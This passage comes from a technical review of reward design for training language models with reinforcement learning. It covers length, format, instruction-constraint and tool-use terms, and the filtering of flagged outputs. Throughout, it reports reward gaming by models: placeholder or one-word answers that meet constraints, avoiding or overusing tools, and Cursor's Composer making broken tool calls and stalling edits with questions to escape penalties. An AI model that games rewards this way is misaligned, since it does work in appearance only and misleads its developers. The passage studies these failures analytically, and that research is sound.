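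After the team switched to the cosine reward, outputs gradually lengthened again. The model then began repeating phrases to earn more reward, so the team added a repetition penalty based on three-word sequences. Even with both terms in place, around step 526 the model put asterisks around nearly every word and added meaningless filler, though it recovered with further training. The final model beat its pre-reinforcement-learning version on three of four medical benchmarks, but there was no run without the length term to show whether that term contributed to the gain.

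He and colleagues also tested a reward for brevity, equal to 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the fraction of the maximum length used. The penalty is so heavy that a correct answer using the whole allowance scores 0, about the same as an immediate wrong guess. On Qwen3-4B, outputs at first became shorter without losing accuracy. Then average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers were getting longer. They conjecture that the pressure to be short had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution, so it produced incoherent text on more and more questions. Training had broken down at that stage rather than led the model to exploit the reward, since long wrong answers score lowest.

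The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The reward measured only how close the length was to 20. The model eventually filled its 256-token allowance with random numbers. Every output was then equally long, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving.

The demonstration is weak evidence about length penalties in general because it is a single run on a small model, with no task reward. A larger model or a lower token limit might have avoided the collapse. Despite the post's title, the demonstration is also a poor example of specification gaming, since an output of 256 characters scores −236 and any 20-character output would have scored 0. It does show that a model can fail to find even a very simple optimum, and that its text can become worthless in the process.

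Reasoning can also disappear when the reward has no length term. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that earned reward only for the correct true-or-false label. Its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some had no real content. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward for picking the better of two research ideas and for using the right format. Late in training, its outputs grew much longer and its reward fell sharply. Output length then fell to 9 tokens, just enough for the format and the answer, and the reward recovered to its earlier level.

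Both papers call this reward hacking, but whether it is depends on what the developers wanted. If they wanted only labels, a model that gives equally good ones in 9 tokens is an improvement. If they wanted reasons that a person could check, they never rewarded the model for giving them, and removing the added terms would not have helped.

### Length penalties that did little or no damage

The best results for a strict limit come from NVIDIA. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, gave zero reward to any answer over 4,000 tokens, the same limit as in the running example. Unlike a brevity bonus, this rule pays nothing for a short wrong answer. With standard GRPO, accuracy on AIME 2024 still fell steadily as outputs shortened. Three changes to the training algorithm reversed the loss:

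- The algorithm divided by a standard deviation taken over the whole batch, not over each question's group.
- It loosened the cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The usual cap had mostly held back rare words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning.
- It discarded questions on which all 16 answers earned the same reward, and sampled others in their place. Early in training, nearly half of all questions had 16 zeros, mostly because every answer was too long.

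With these changes, average output length for a 7-billion-parameter model fell by 69%, from 7,747 tokens to 2,405. Accuracy rose on all five maths benchmarks, though on AIME 2024 only from 55.4% to 55.6%. Liu and colleagues also tried more elaborate length penalties with the same algorithm, which changed the balance between accuracy and length but gave no better trade-off than the simple limit. The recipe was less successful on a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, with a limit of 6,000 tokens. Outputs became 55% shorter, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. The researchers attribute this drop in accuracy to public training data that was too easy for the model.

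Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, got worse results from a strict limit. A 4,000-token limit cut accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 32.5%, and an 8,000-token limit cut it to 34.8%. They attribute the drop to the fixed limit, which they say leaves too little room for hard problems. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that the training algorithm matters at least as much, but the two teams didn't test the same combinations.

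Li and colleagues also tried adding a length term to the task reward, but this lowered the task reward at every weight they tested. Training collapsed when they used the length term from the reasoning model Kimi k1.5, which penalises long answers even when they are wrong. They succeeded by multiplying the task reward by a factor that shrinks as an answer gets longer than its group's average, so a wrong answer earns zero at any length. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose to 44.0%, with about a third fewer tokens than standard GRPO.

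Giving no reward for wrong answers isn't enough by itself to preserve accuracy. Li and colleagues tested another method that penalises length only in correct answers. It maintained accuracy on AIME 2024, but on the easier MATH-500 it scored 76.0% with one penalty weight and 60.5% with another, compared with 87.2% for standard GRPO. A likely reason is the cancellation described in the previous section, since every answer in a group is often correct on easy questions. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also reports that penalties of this kind often reduce accuracy, in part because they don't match the difficulty of the question.

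Tan and colleagues addressed this problem. They gave a reward of −1 to any output that ran past the maximum length. Among the other outputs, they penalised length only in correct answers, then adjusted the advantages so that every correct answer had a positive advantage and no wrong answer did. They also weakened the reinforcement of text written after the model first reached the right answer. Outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model became 39% shorter, and average accuracy rose from 69.3% to 71.1%, almost matching the 71.3% from GRPO without a length penalty. On the hardest benchmarks, its accuracy was two to three points below GRPO's. When the reinforcement of later text was not weakened, average accuracy was 68.9%, slightly below the starting model's, so the length penalty was not the main source of the accuracy.

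He and colleagues chose whether to reward or penalise length separately for each question. Their method sorts a group's answers by length and compares the accuracy of the shorter half with that of the longer half. It subtracts the length term if the shorter answers are more accurate and adds it if the longer ones are. When the halves are equally accurate, as always happens when every answer is right or every answer is wrong, the method drops the term, so it no longer affects the groups where cancellation does the most harm. The method improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 4 percentage points and used up to 37% fewer tokens than the starting model.

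Suppose a model's reward is its accuracy minus a fixed penalty λ for each token it writes. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) points out that the best length is then the one where an extra token adds exactly λ to accuracy. With the penalty of 0.02 per thousand tokens from the previous section, the model earns the most reward by stopping once another thousand tokens would add less than two percentage points, even if accuracy is still rising. The paper proposes rewarding length at first and introducing the penalty only after accuracy has levelled off. This may help the model learn, but the same trade-off applies once the penalty is introduced. Too large a penalty can reduce accuracy by far more than a few points. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) warns that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs.

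A length penalty with a single setting for all questions can also be too weak. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), an ordinary length penalty reduced reasoning by only 5.9% on a set of competition problems, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%. An analysis of stored outputs suggested giving each problem its own budget, based on the lengths of its correct answers. About 48% of problems would then give a useful training signal, and about 1% would give none.

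Some tasks seem to tolerate a simple length penalty. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted a penalty of up to 0.5 from the reward on a task with a yes-or-no answer, and found that this balanced accuracy and compute surprisingly well. The researchers expected more difficulty with long-form writing, where length is part of what the task requires.

A length penalty can prevent gaming when the rest of the reward favours long answers. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without the penalty gave answers that quickly grew longer, while its reasoning stayed about the same length. With the penalty, both grew together, and the answers stayed shorter than without it.

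### Training on format and length alone

Xin and colleagues went further and removed correct answers from the reward. In one version, the model earned 1 for putting a valid mathematical expression in the answer box, whether or not it was right. Another version added a length reward that peaked at half the maximum length and fell away on either side. They compared both with training on correct answers, using average accuracy on three maths benchmarks:

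| Model | Before training | Correct answers | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra maths training | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

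For the first 15 steps, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved as fast with the format reward as with a reward for correct answers, and those steps accounted for about 85% of the total gain. The format-only run barely improved after that, even with 100 steps of training. Some of the early gain probably came because the grading program could read more of the answers. In a separate test on MATH-500, format-only training raised the share of well-formatted outputs from 87.3% to 96.3%, and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%.

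With the length reward added, the Qwen model scored 3.8 points higher than the version trained on correct answers, but more than half of that gap comes from two extra correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Xin and colleagues argue that the reward draws out ability the model already has. When they gave each model 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved nearly as many problems as the one trained on format and length. They expect little benefit for models that start out weak at the task.

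The effect of the length reward also depended on the length at which it peaked. When Xin and colleagues moved the peak to a tenth of the maximum length, outputs kept shrinking and accuracy fell after an early rise. With the peak at the maximum, outputs quickly reached the limit. At the default setting, repetition dropped in the first 15 steps and stayed low on average, although in one published example the model repeats the same failed algebra several times on a problem it can't solve. Yeo and colleagues saw persistent padding only with enough training, so a run of around 100 steps may be too short to rule it out.

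## What models did with format, instruction and tool-use terms

Rules about wording, format and tool use test for visible features of an output, which a model can often produce with far less effort than the task takes. The model can use a keyword the required three times without answering the question, put only a placeholder in a section marked for reasoning, or earn a bonus for a tool call that doesn't contribute to the answer.

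### Instruction constraints

People often attach constraints to a request, such as a word to include or a limit on repetition. These suit reinforcement learning because a short program can check them. IFTrain, a public training set from 2025, pairs ordinary user requests with such constraints. Its reward is 1 if the output meets every constraint and 1/256 if it misses any. There is no task reward, because the program never checks whether the output does what the user asked.

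In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO. For comparison, they trained the same model on their own dataset, LIFT-Train, whose reward also scores content. Every 10 steps, they sampled 200 outputs on prompts the model had not trained on.

| | Before training | Step 180 | Step 390 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFTrain: median length in words | 114 | 28.5 | 18 |
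| IFTrain: outputs under 30 words that scored at least 0.8 | not given | 28.5% | 38% |
| LIFT-Train: median length in words | 389 to 533.5 throughout | | |
| LIFT-Train: outputs under 30 words that scored at least 0.8 | 0% throughout | | |

IFTrain has only two reward values, so any output that scored at least 0.8 had met all its constraints. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered only "China" and earned full reward. Another prompt asked how many solutions an equation has and required quotation marks nested three deep. The model wrote a long string of quotation marks around ascending numbers, which also earned full reward. By step 390 it was also producing empty section headings and repeating single phrases at length.

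The collapse was obvious only from the length of the outputs and from reading them. The reward had reached its maximum by step 180. At that step, the model's scores had risen by 5.2 points on IFEval and 16 points on IFBench, which check similar constraints, and had fallen by only 1.8 points on AdvancedIF and 0.8 on ComplexBench, which also grade content.

In LIFT-Train, the model writes a document on a given topic, usually following an outline. Each constraint belongs to one section, and the grader checks only that section for it. In an example from the matching benchmark, about the ice hockey world championships, the history section must be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times, describe the origins of the championships and explain their significance. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and a language model judge checks the other two requirements.

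Following the outline counts for 10% of the reward, and the average result on all other constraints counts for 90%. Goldstein and colleagues write that an output gets almost no reward if it satisfies the formatting rules but isn't a meaningful document. The formula seems to give such an output more than that, because the 90% includes the language and word-count rules as well as the content requirements. A history section in German that only repeated "tournament" would still meet half of its constraints. But the model would lose the credit for the other half, whereas under IFTrain ignoring the request did not reduce the reward.

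Tying constraints to sections also makes the judge more reliable. In a test on 305 texts, human annotators decided that 78 failed their requirement. The judge accepted 68 of those 78 when it saw the whole document and 45 when it saw only the relevant part. Since 45 is still more than half, a model trained for longer might learn to satisfy the judge without satisfying a reader.

LIFT-Train avoided the collapse even without its sections. Output lengths remained healthy when Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version without outlines, which still scored content but applied every constraint to the whole output, as IFTrain does. This suggests that scoring content prevented the collapse, although the prompts also differed. LIFT-Train asks for documents on encyclopedia topics, while IFTrain takes its requests from chat logs. LIFT-Train brought little improvement beyond its own benchmark, adding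 0.9 points on AdvancedIF and 0.3 on ComplexBench.

IFTrain's creators had noticed a similar loss of quality, and they used a general-purpose quality model to add a bonus or penalty for outputs that met the constraints. Goldstein and colleagues object that a general quality score doesn't separate doing the requested task from satisfying the constraints. Their run used the constraint checker without this score, so it doesn't show how well the score works.

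### Format rules

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model had to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. With an early version of the format rule, they repeatedly saw seven kinds of behaviour that they call reward hacking:

- answering directly, with no reasoning section
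- putting the reasoning inside the answer tags
- guessing repeatedly without proper reasoning
- adding irrelevant nonsense to the answer
- arranging a correct answer so that the program could not extract it
- going back to reasoning after giving an answer
- repeating the question, or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here", in place of reasoning

A correct answer that the program can't extract is a formatting mistake rather than an exploit, because it earns less reward than it should. The placeholder is the clearest case of gaming, since it fills the reasoning section with almost no work.

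Xie and colleagues tightened the format rule each time they found a problem. In the final version, each tag had to appear exactly once and in the right order, the reasoning had to be genuine, and the program had to be able to extract the answer. Correct format earned 1 point and incorrect format lost 1. A correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5, and a missing or unreadable one lost 2. A well-formatted output therefore scored 3 if its answer was right and −0.5 if it was wrong.

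The paper describes the result as nearly unhackable. Some of the protection probably came from the task, because a program can easily count tags but can't easily tell whether reasoning is genuine. The training puzzles had three to seven characters. A random guess is fully correct one time in eight with three characters and one time in 128 with seven, so a model that skipped the reasoning would lose most of the reward for correct answers. Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89% after training. This gain reflects the whole training recipe, and the format rule may have contributed little.

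A format penalty can also fail because it conflicts with how the model already writes. Xie and colleagues first tried Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model that tended to write blocks of Python code, which broke the format. Penalising particular styles didn't fully solve the problem, and they built their final system on a general-purpose model instead.

The language-consistency reward in *DeepSeek-R1*, which increases with the share of words in the target language, is harder to game because text in one language is most of what DeepSeek wanted. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an analysis of the model's reasoning, DeepSeek added the reward after supervised training on reasoning examples that included text corrected by people. Those examples were not enough to keep the language stable, since the smaller model in DeepSeek's test had trained on the same starting data and its language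 still drifted without the reward.

Xie and colleagues argue for a similar penalty because they think mixing languages harms reasoning. Outputs containing certain foreign words scored lower in their experiments, but this is only a correlation, and difficult puzzles could cause both the mixing and the wrong answers. DeepSeek's test is better evidence because it compares training with and without the reward for keeping to one language. The reward slightly lowered coding performance and brought no clear gain in maths.

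Leaving language out of the reward may harm users who write in less common languages more than including it would. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that during GRPO training a model's reasoning reverts to the language that dominated its original training data. Performance in languages with little training data fell severely.

A model can also fail on format when the reward contains no format rule. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of maths, coding, translation and conversation. The prompts for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, told the model to put four hash marks before its answer. Those for the harder MATH benchmark asked for the answer in a marked box. Three of the runs took their rewards from reward models, which are networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. In all three, the model began to use the box for both benchmarks:

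| Reward used in training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Skywork reward model based on Llama | 0.0 | 35.8 |
| Seed-X reward model | 0.0 | 72.6 |
| Skywork reward model based on Qwen | 0.0 | 67.0 |
| Task-specific rules, with a check of the final number for maths | 95.3 | 53.8 |

Feng and colleagues traced the zeros to the format by reading the outputs. The model had stopped following one instruction that the reward models did not account for, and using a single format everywhere is easier than adapting to each prompt. It had probably not forgotten how to do arithmetic, since MATH scores rose in the same runs. Some of that rise may also come from formatting, because every answer now appeared where the MATH grader looked for it.

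Feng and colleagues call this format hacking, but no format bonus caused it. The failure is closer to the language drift that DeepSeek had to correct, because in both cases the model failed to meet a requirement that the reward did not measure. When the maths reward depended on the program finding the right number, the model kept to the GSM8K format without a separate format term.

### A tool-use term that rewarded doing nothing

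Tool use is harder to specify because the right number of calls depends on the question. *S1-VL* (2026), from the group ScienceOne AI, describes a model that answers scientific questions about images. It can write short programs to crop or enlarge part of an image, then examine the result. The original reward for this stage of training was

$$R = 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{con}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{tool}}$$

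Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The consistency score $r_{\text{con}}$ averages a language model judge's checks of whether the reasoning supports the answer and whether the last cropped image contains the information needed to answer. The tool term $r_{\text{tool}}$ was meant to prevent wasteful calls. It gave the full score for zero calls or one call, and less for each further call.

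The model learned never to call the tool. An output with no calls got the full efficiency score and avoided the check on the cropped image. If an output without a crop also gets the full consistency score whenever its reasoning supports its answer, a crop that fails the check lowers the reward by 0.15, half of the consistency term. If half of the model's crops failed, a call would then lower the reward by 0.075 on average and would have to raise accuracy by 15 percentage points to make up for it. Answering directly was safer early in training, when the model was still bad at cropping.

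In the revised reward, the efficiency term is 0 for no calls, 1 for one call, and then follows half a cosine wave down to 0 at the maximum of eight calls. Its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and a new bonus of 0.1 goes to any output with at least one call. Broken formatting now sets the whole reward to −1. The two tool terms together pay the following:

| Number of calls | Original reward | Revised reward |
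|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | below 0.20 | 0.195 |
| 4 | lower still | 0.16 |
| 8 | lower still | 0.10 |

The revision removed the reward for avoiding the tool but created one for using it needlessly. A single useless crop gains 0.20 from the tool terms and loses at most 0.15 from the consistency term, so it raises the reward by at least 0.05 if accuracy is unchanged. The printed formula includes the tool terms even when the answer is wrong. Under that formula, if a model satisfied the consistency checks, calling the tool could lower its accuracy by up to 40 percentage points before its average reward fell. The accompanying text instead says that a wrong answer reduces the whole reward to 0. A consistent correct answer would then earn 1.0 with one call and 0.8 without, so the model could lose up to a fifth of its correct answers before its average reward fell.

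*S1-VL* reports that after the revision, the reward curves became more stable and the model no longer avoided the tool. Those curves can't show whether the tool calls were useful. Benchmark results give some indirect support. On HRBench-4K, which tests fine detail in large images, the final model scored 91.4, compared with 86.4 when the researchers skipped this stage of training. That comparison measures the effect of the whole stage, not of the reward change alone.

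Unnecessary tool calls can also lower a model's score. In an earlier, supervised stage, the researchers removed image operations from examples where they contributed little to the answer. Without this step, the model called the tool unnecessarily and scored 51.4 instead of 58.4 on a medical image benchmark.

### Bonuses for calling a tool

A common response to tool avoidance is to give a bonus for calling the tool only when the answer is also correct. This still favours calling the tool when the model can answer correctly with or without it. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 without a call and 1 + λ with one, calling gives a higher expected reward as long as accuracy with the tool is more than 1/(1 + λ) of accuracy without it. For a bonus of 0.1, this threshold is about 91%.

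Kim, Tan and Kim (2026), in *Diversity Over Frequency*, tested such a conditioned bonus on an agent that could zoom in on parts of a photograph. The questions concerned spatial relations, such as which of two objects a person is facing. The agent had already learned to use the tool and called it in about 20% of outputs at the start. They compared the bonus with a reward for correct answers alone, with a complete ban on the tool, and with a method that encouraged variety:

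| Training | Outputs with a tool call at the end | Accuracy on 3DSRBench | Accuracy on CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Correct answers only | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Correct answers plus tool bonus | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Correct answers only, tool banned | 0% | 58.1% | not given |
| Correct answers plus variety term | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
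| Variety term, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% | not given |

With the tool-use bonus, the model called the tool in every output, but its accuracy on the main benchmark was only 0.7 points higher than without the bonus. On CV-Bench-3D, a separate test of depth perception, the model trained with the bonus scored 3.1 points below its starting score. A second bonus, which was larger when the model rarely used the tool on a question, produced the same pattern.

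In its extra calls, the model cropped mostly the same areas. At step 40, the model trained with the bonus made about three times as many crops per question as the one trained without it. The overlap between crops for the same question was almost identical in the two models, at 0.557 and 0.554, where 1 means that two crops cover exactly the same area.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why calls rose to 100%. The training code Kim and colleagues used discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. Once the bonus is added, a group of correct answers in which only some call the tool has unequal rewards, so the code keeps it. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales up the difference, so a small bonus favours calling the tool as strongly as a large one would.

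The best run used a different added term, which encouraged the model to spread its probability over more possible next words, but only when variety fell below a target. Tool use still faded to about 3%, but accuracy reached 62.9%. Without access to the tool, the same term gave no improvement. Kim and colleagues conclude that varied early use of the tool helped the model learn, even though the model later stopped needing it. When the term's weight was fixed, a small weight had almost no effect, and larger weights could produce mixed languages or repetitive loops. The 62.9% is the best score during the run, so it may slightly overstate the method's accuracy. However, the three main methods ranked in the same order on a set of medical images with a wider range of tools: 46.3% when rewarding correct answers only, 47.2% with the bonus and 48.8% with the variety term.

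These results are evidence against using the number of tool calls to measure skill. Some methods, such as AOVO, train tool use without a tool reward. A call count also doesn't show whether the calls work. The coding company Cursor encountered this problem when its model learned to make broken tool calls.

### Separating helpful calls from harmful ones

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, developed a way to measure what the calls contribute. They tested each saved version of a model twice on the same questions, once without the tool and once with it available. Comparing the two answers to each question gives four quantities:

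- **Call gain:** the model fails without the tool, then calls it and succeeds.
- **Schema gain:** the model fails without the tool, then succeeds when the tool is available but makes no call. The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt.
- **Call harm:** the model succeeds without the tool, then calls it and fails.
- **Schema harm:** the model succeeds without the tool, then fails when the tool is available, again without calling it.

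The two gains minus the two harms equal the difference in accuracy between the tests. Each quantity is also a product of three factors. For call gain, these are

$$P(\text{fails without tool}) \times P(\text{calls} \mid \text{fails without tool}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{calls, fails without tool})$$

The second factor measures how often the model calls the tool on such questions, and the third measures how well those calls work. A bonus can raise the second factor without changing the third.

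In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without a tool. Calling the tool fixes a quarter of its wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its right ones. If the model calls the tool on half of each group, it fixes 5 answers and spoils 3, for a net gain of 2. If a bonus makes it call the tool on every question, and the calls work as well as before, it fixes 10 and spoils 6, so doubling tool use raises the net gain to 4.

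Ma and colleagues first trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, rewarding only correct answers. Both models could use a tool to crop and enlarge images, but only Qwen3-VL had trained with it before.

| | Qwen2.5-VL before | Qwen2.5-VL after | Qwen3-VL before | Qwen3-VL after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the tool | 48.4% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 69.3% |
| Accuracy with the tool available | 41.9% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 74.2% |
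| Calls that fix an answer the model gets wrong without the tool | 9.7% | 13.2% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| Calls that spoil an answer the model gets right without the tool | 39.8% | 4.4% | 15.7% | 6.8% |

Most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no access to the tool. Training made the tool calls much less harmful but barely better at correcting mistakes. The third row slightly understates progress, because the questions a model still fails become harder as it improves. On the questions the models had failed at the start, their calls became more successful.

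In another run, Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 for outputs that called the tool and answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, both on questions it could answer without help and on those it could not. Call gain and call harm both rose, while the success rate of calls on the difficult questions improved only modestly. The bonus was the same whether or not a question needed the tool, so it gave the model no incentive to distinguish between the two kinds of question. Qwen3-VL changed little, probably because it could already use the tool.

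More tool calls could still have helped on some questions. After training with the correctness-only reward, Qwen2.5-VL still failed, with or without the tool, on 370 questions from three benchmarks that it had failed from the start. It had not called the tool on 271 of them. Two of the researchers examined 100 of these and judged that it should have called the tool in 82. They also examined the 99 failures in which it had called the tool, and found that it had cropped the wrong area in 52. Ma and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding calls that fix a wrong answer and penalising calls that turn a right answer into a wrong one. To do that, a developer would need to know how the model performs on each question without the tool, which can't be worked out from the number of calls.

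## Discarding or penalising flagged outputs

A program can flag outputs that plainly break a rule, such as an answer that runs past the length limit, a tool call that the software can't parse, or a coding solution that tampers with its own tests. The developer can either subtract points for the fault, which adds another term to the reward, or filter flagged outputs out of the update. Filtering leaves the reward formula the same, but it changes what the model gains by breaking the rule.

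### Why a filter is not neutral

Suppose a success scores +1, a failure scores −1, and the filter discards any output with a broken tool call, so that it counts as 0. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns on average

$$p \times 1 + (1 - p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

The average reward for an attempt is negative whenever *p*, the probability that the model solves the task, is below one half. A broken call then earns more than an attempt. On a task that the model solves 15% of the time, an attempt earns −0.7 on average and a broken call earns 0.

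In GRPO, it makes no difference whether a failure scores −1 or 0, because the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. A discarded rollout has an advantage of zero, the same as one that scores exactly the average, so breaking the rule gives a higher expected advantage when a rollout's chance of success is below the group average. If 60% of the rollouts left in a group are correct, a rollout that has taken a wrong turn and has a 20% chance of recovering has an expected advantage of (0.2 − 0.6) / 0.49, or about −0.8, compared with 0 if it breaks the rule and is discarded.

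The same thing happens with the four answers from the maths model. A filter at 4,000 tokens gives wrong answer C (3,000 tokens) an advantage of −1 and wrong answer D (12,000 tokens) an advantage of 0, so training suppresses C but not D, even though only D exceeded the limit.

A filter can also increase rule-breaking without any update that rewards it. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, so when training makes one kind less likely, the others must take up the difference. Take a hard question on which 10% of outputs succeed, 60% fail honestly and 30% break the rule. Suppose one update multiplies the weight of successes by 1.65, divides the weight of failures by 1.65 and doesn't touch the discarded outputs:

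| Outcome | Before | Weight after the update | Share after rescaling to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 10% | 16.5 | 20% |
| Honest failure | 60% | 36.4 | 44% |
| Broken rule, discarded | 30% | 30.0 | 36% |

In this simple model, small updates raise the share of broken outputs whenever honest failures outnumber successes, so the effect stops once the language model gets good at the task. If the language model cannot do the task and every honest failure gets a fixed negative score, only broken outputs can become more likely.

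### Composer's broken tool calls

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, with rewards based on customers' reactions to the model in real use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor at first discarded examples with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

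Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training can produce them without any intent. If broken calls are not penalised on tasks where honest attempts usually are, training will favour broken calls on those tasks. The account is evidence that a commercial system can fail in this way, but it gives no figures for how often Composer made broken calls and no comparison run, so it cannot show how readily the failure occurs.

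The second Composer case involved no filter. Part of the reward came from the model's edits, and bad edits could lose points, so Composer could avoid the penalty by not writing code. It began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in its reward function meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have dropped steeply without intervention. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward function.

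As with the broken calls, the model could ask a question to get a certain reward of zero instead of risking a negative one. This is harder to fix. The developer can treat every broken call as a fault, but a question is sometimes the right response, so a flat penalty on questions would push the model back towards careless editing.

Malformed calls can also become more common when the developer neither discards nor penalises them. In an early version of *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, the software returned an error message after a malformed tool call and let the model continue. After about 40 steps of training, Qwen3-4B often collapsed into producing so many malformed calls that the run crashed. The researchers then changed the software to end the rollout at the first malformed call and score it as a format violation.

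### Outputs that run past the length limit

The best-studied filter removes answers cut off by the length limit. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, so a cut-off answer would normally score −1 even if its reasoning was sound. The researchers saw this as noise in the reward and first tried a filter that drops cut-off answers from the update.

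They also designed a soft penalty that starts before the limit. Answers up to 16,384 tokens lose nothing. Over the next 4,096 tokens the penalty grows in a straight line from 0 to 1, and generation stops at 20,480. Added to the task reward, it gives these totals:

| Output length in tokens | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 16,384 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 18,432 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 20,480 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

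A correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one, and a short wrong answer earns no bonus. But the penalty is large near the limit. To earn the same average reward as an approach that finishes before the penalty starts, one that uses all of the extra 4,096 tokens has to be 50 percentage points more accurate.

In *DAPO*, the filter raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30 to 36. Another change raised it to 38, and the soft penalty then raised it to 41. The researchers added each technique to the previous ones, so the gains might differ in another order.

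He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, looked more closely at where the gain from such a filter comes from. They split accuracy into two factors:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{share of answers that finish} \times \text{accuracy of the finished answers}$$

Training can raise the score by getting the model to finish more answers or by improving the answers it finishes. An 8,000-token limit cut off about 40% of the answers at the start of one run, and most of the improvement in the first 100 steps came from finishing more often. He and colleagues wanted training to concentrate on the quality of finished answers, so they tried two versions of the filter on a 7-billion-parameter model. Both gave cut-off answers an advantage of zero, but one still counted them as zeros in the group average and the other left them out.

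| Treatment of cut-off answers | Share cut off | Accuracy of finished answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | fell most | dropped sharply at first | rose |
| Discard, but keep in the average | in between | dropped sharply at first | rose |
| Discard, and leave out of the average | rose | rose | fell |

In the last row, the model did better on the answers that were counted in training but worse overall, because more and more of its answers were not counted. He and colleagues call this "a form of reward hacking". This result is the best direct evidence that probability can move towards discarded outputs.

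The two filters have different effects because only one keeps cut-off answers in the average reward. Let *p* be the accuracy of finished answers and *q* the share of answers cut off. If cut-off answers count as wrong, the average advantage of finished answers is *p* higher than that of cut-off ones, before any division by the standard deviation. If the filter discards cut-off answers but keeps their zeros in the average, the average is (1 − *q*)*p*, and the gap falls to *p* − (1 − *q*)*p* = *qp*. With 40% of answers cut off, the pressure to finish is 40% of what it would be without the filter, and it weakens as fewer answers are cut off. If the filter also removes cut-off answers from the average, both groups have an average advantage of zero, so there is no pressure to finish.

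When the researchers later allowed 32,000 tokens, all three models reached the same accuracy on AIME 2024, and the model trained without a filter used fewer tokens. Skywork left the filter out of its final recipe.

Other teams got better results from the filter, mostly with tight limits. NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) tested it in four successive stages of training, starting each comparison from the same model. It clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of outputs initially exceeded the limit. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 and had almost gone at 24,000. At 32,000 the filter did harm:

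| Benchmark | Filter at 32,000 tokens | Negative reward instead |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

The gaps on the two maths tests are small, given the paper's reported standard deviation of about 0.7 points for AIME 2024 scores. But all four gaps point in the same direction, and they still did when the researchers gave the models 64,000 tokens at test time.

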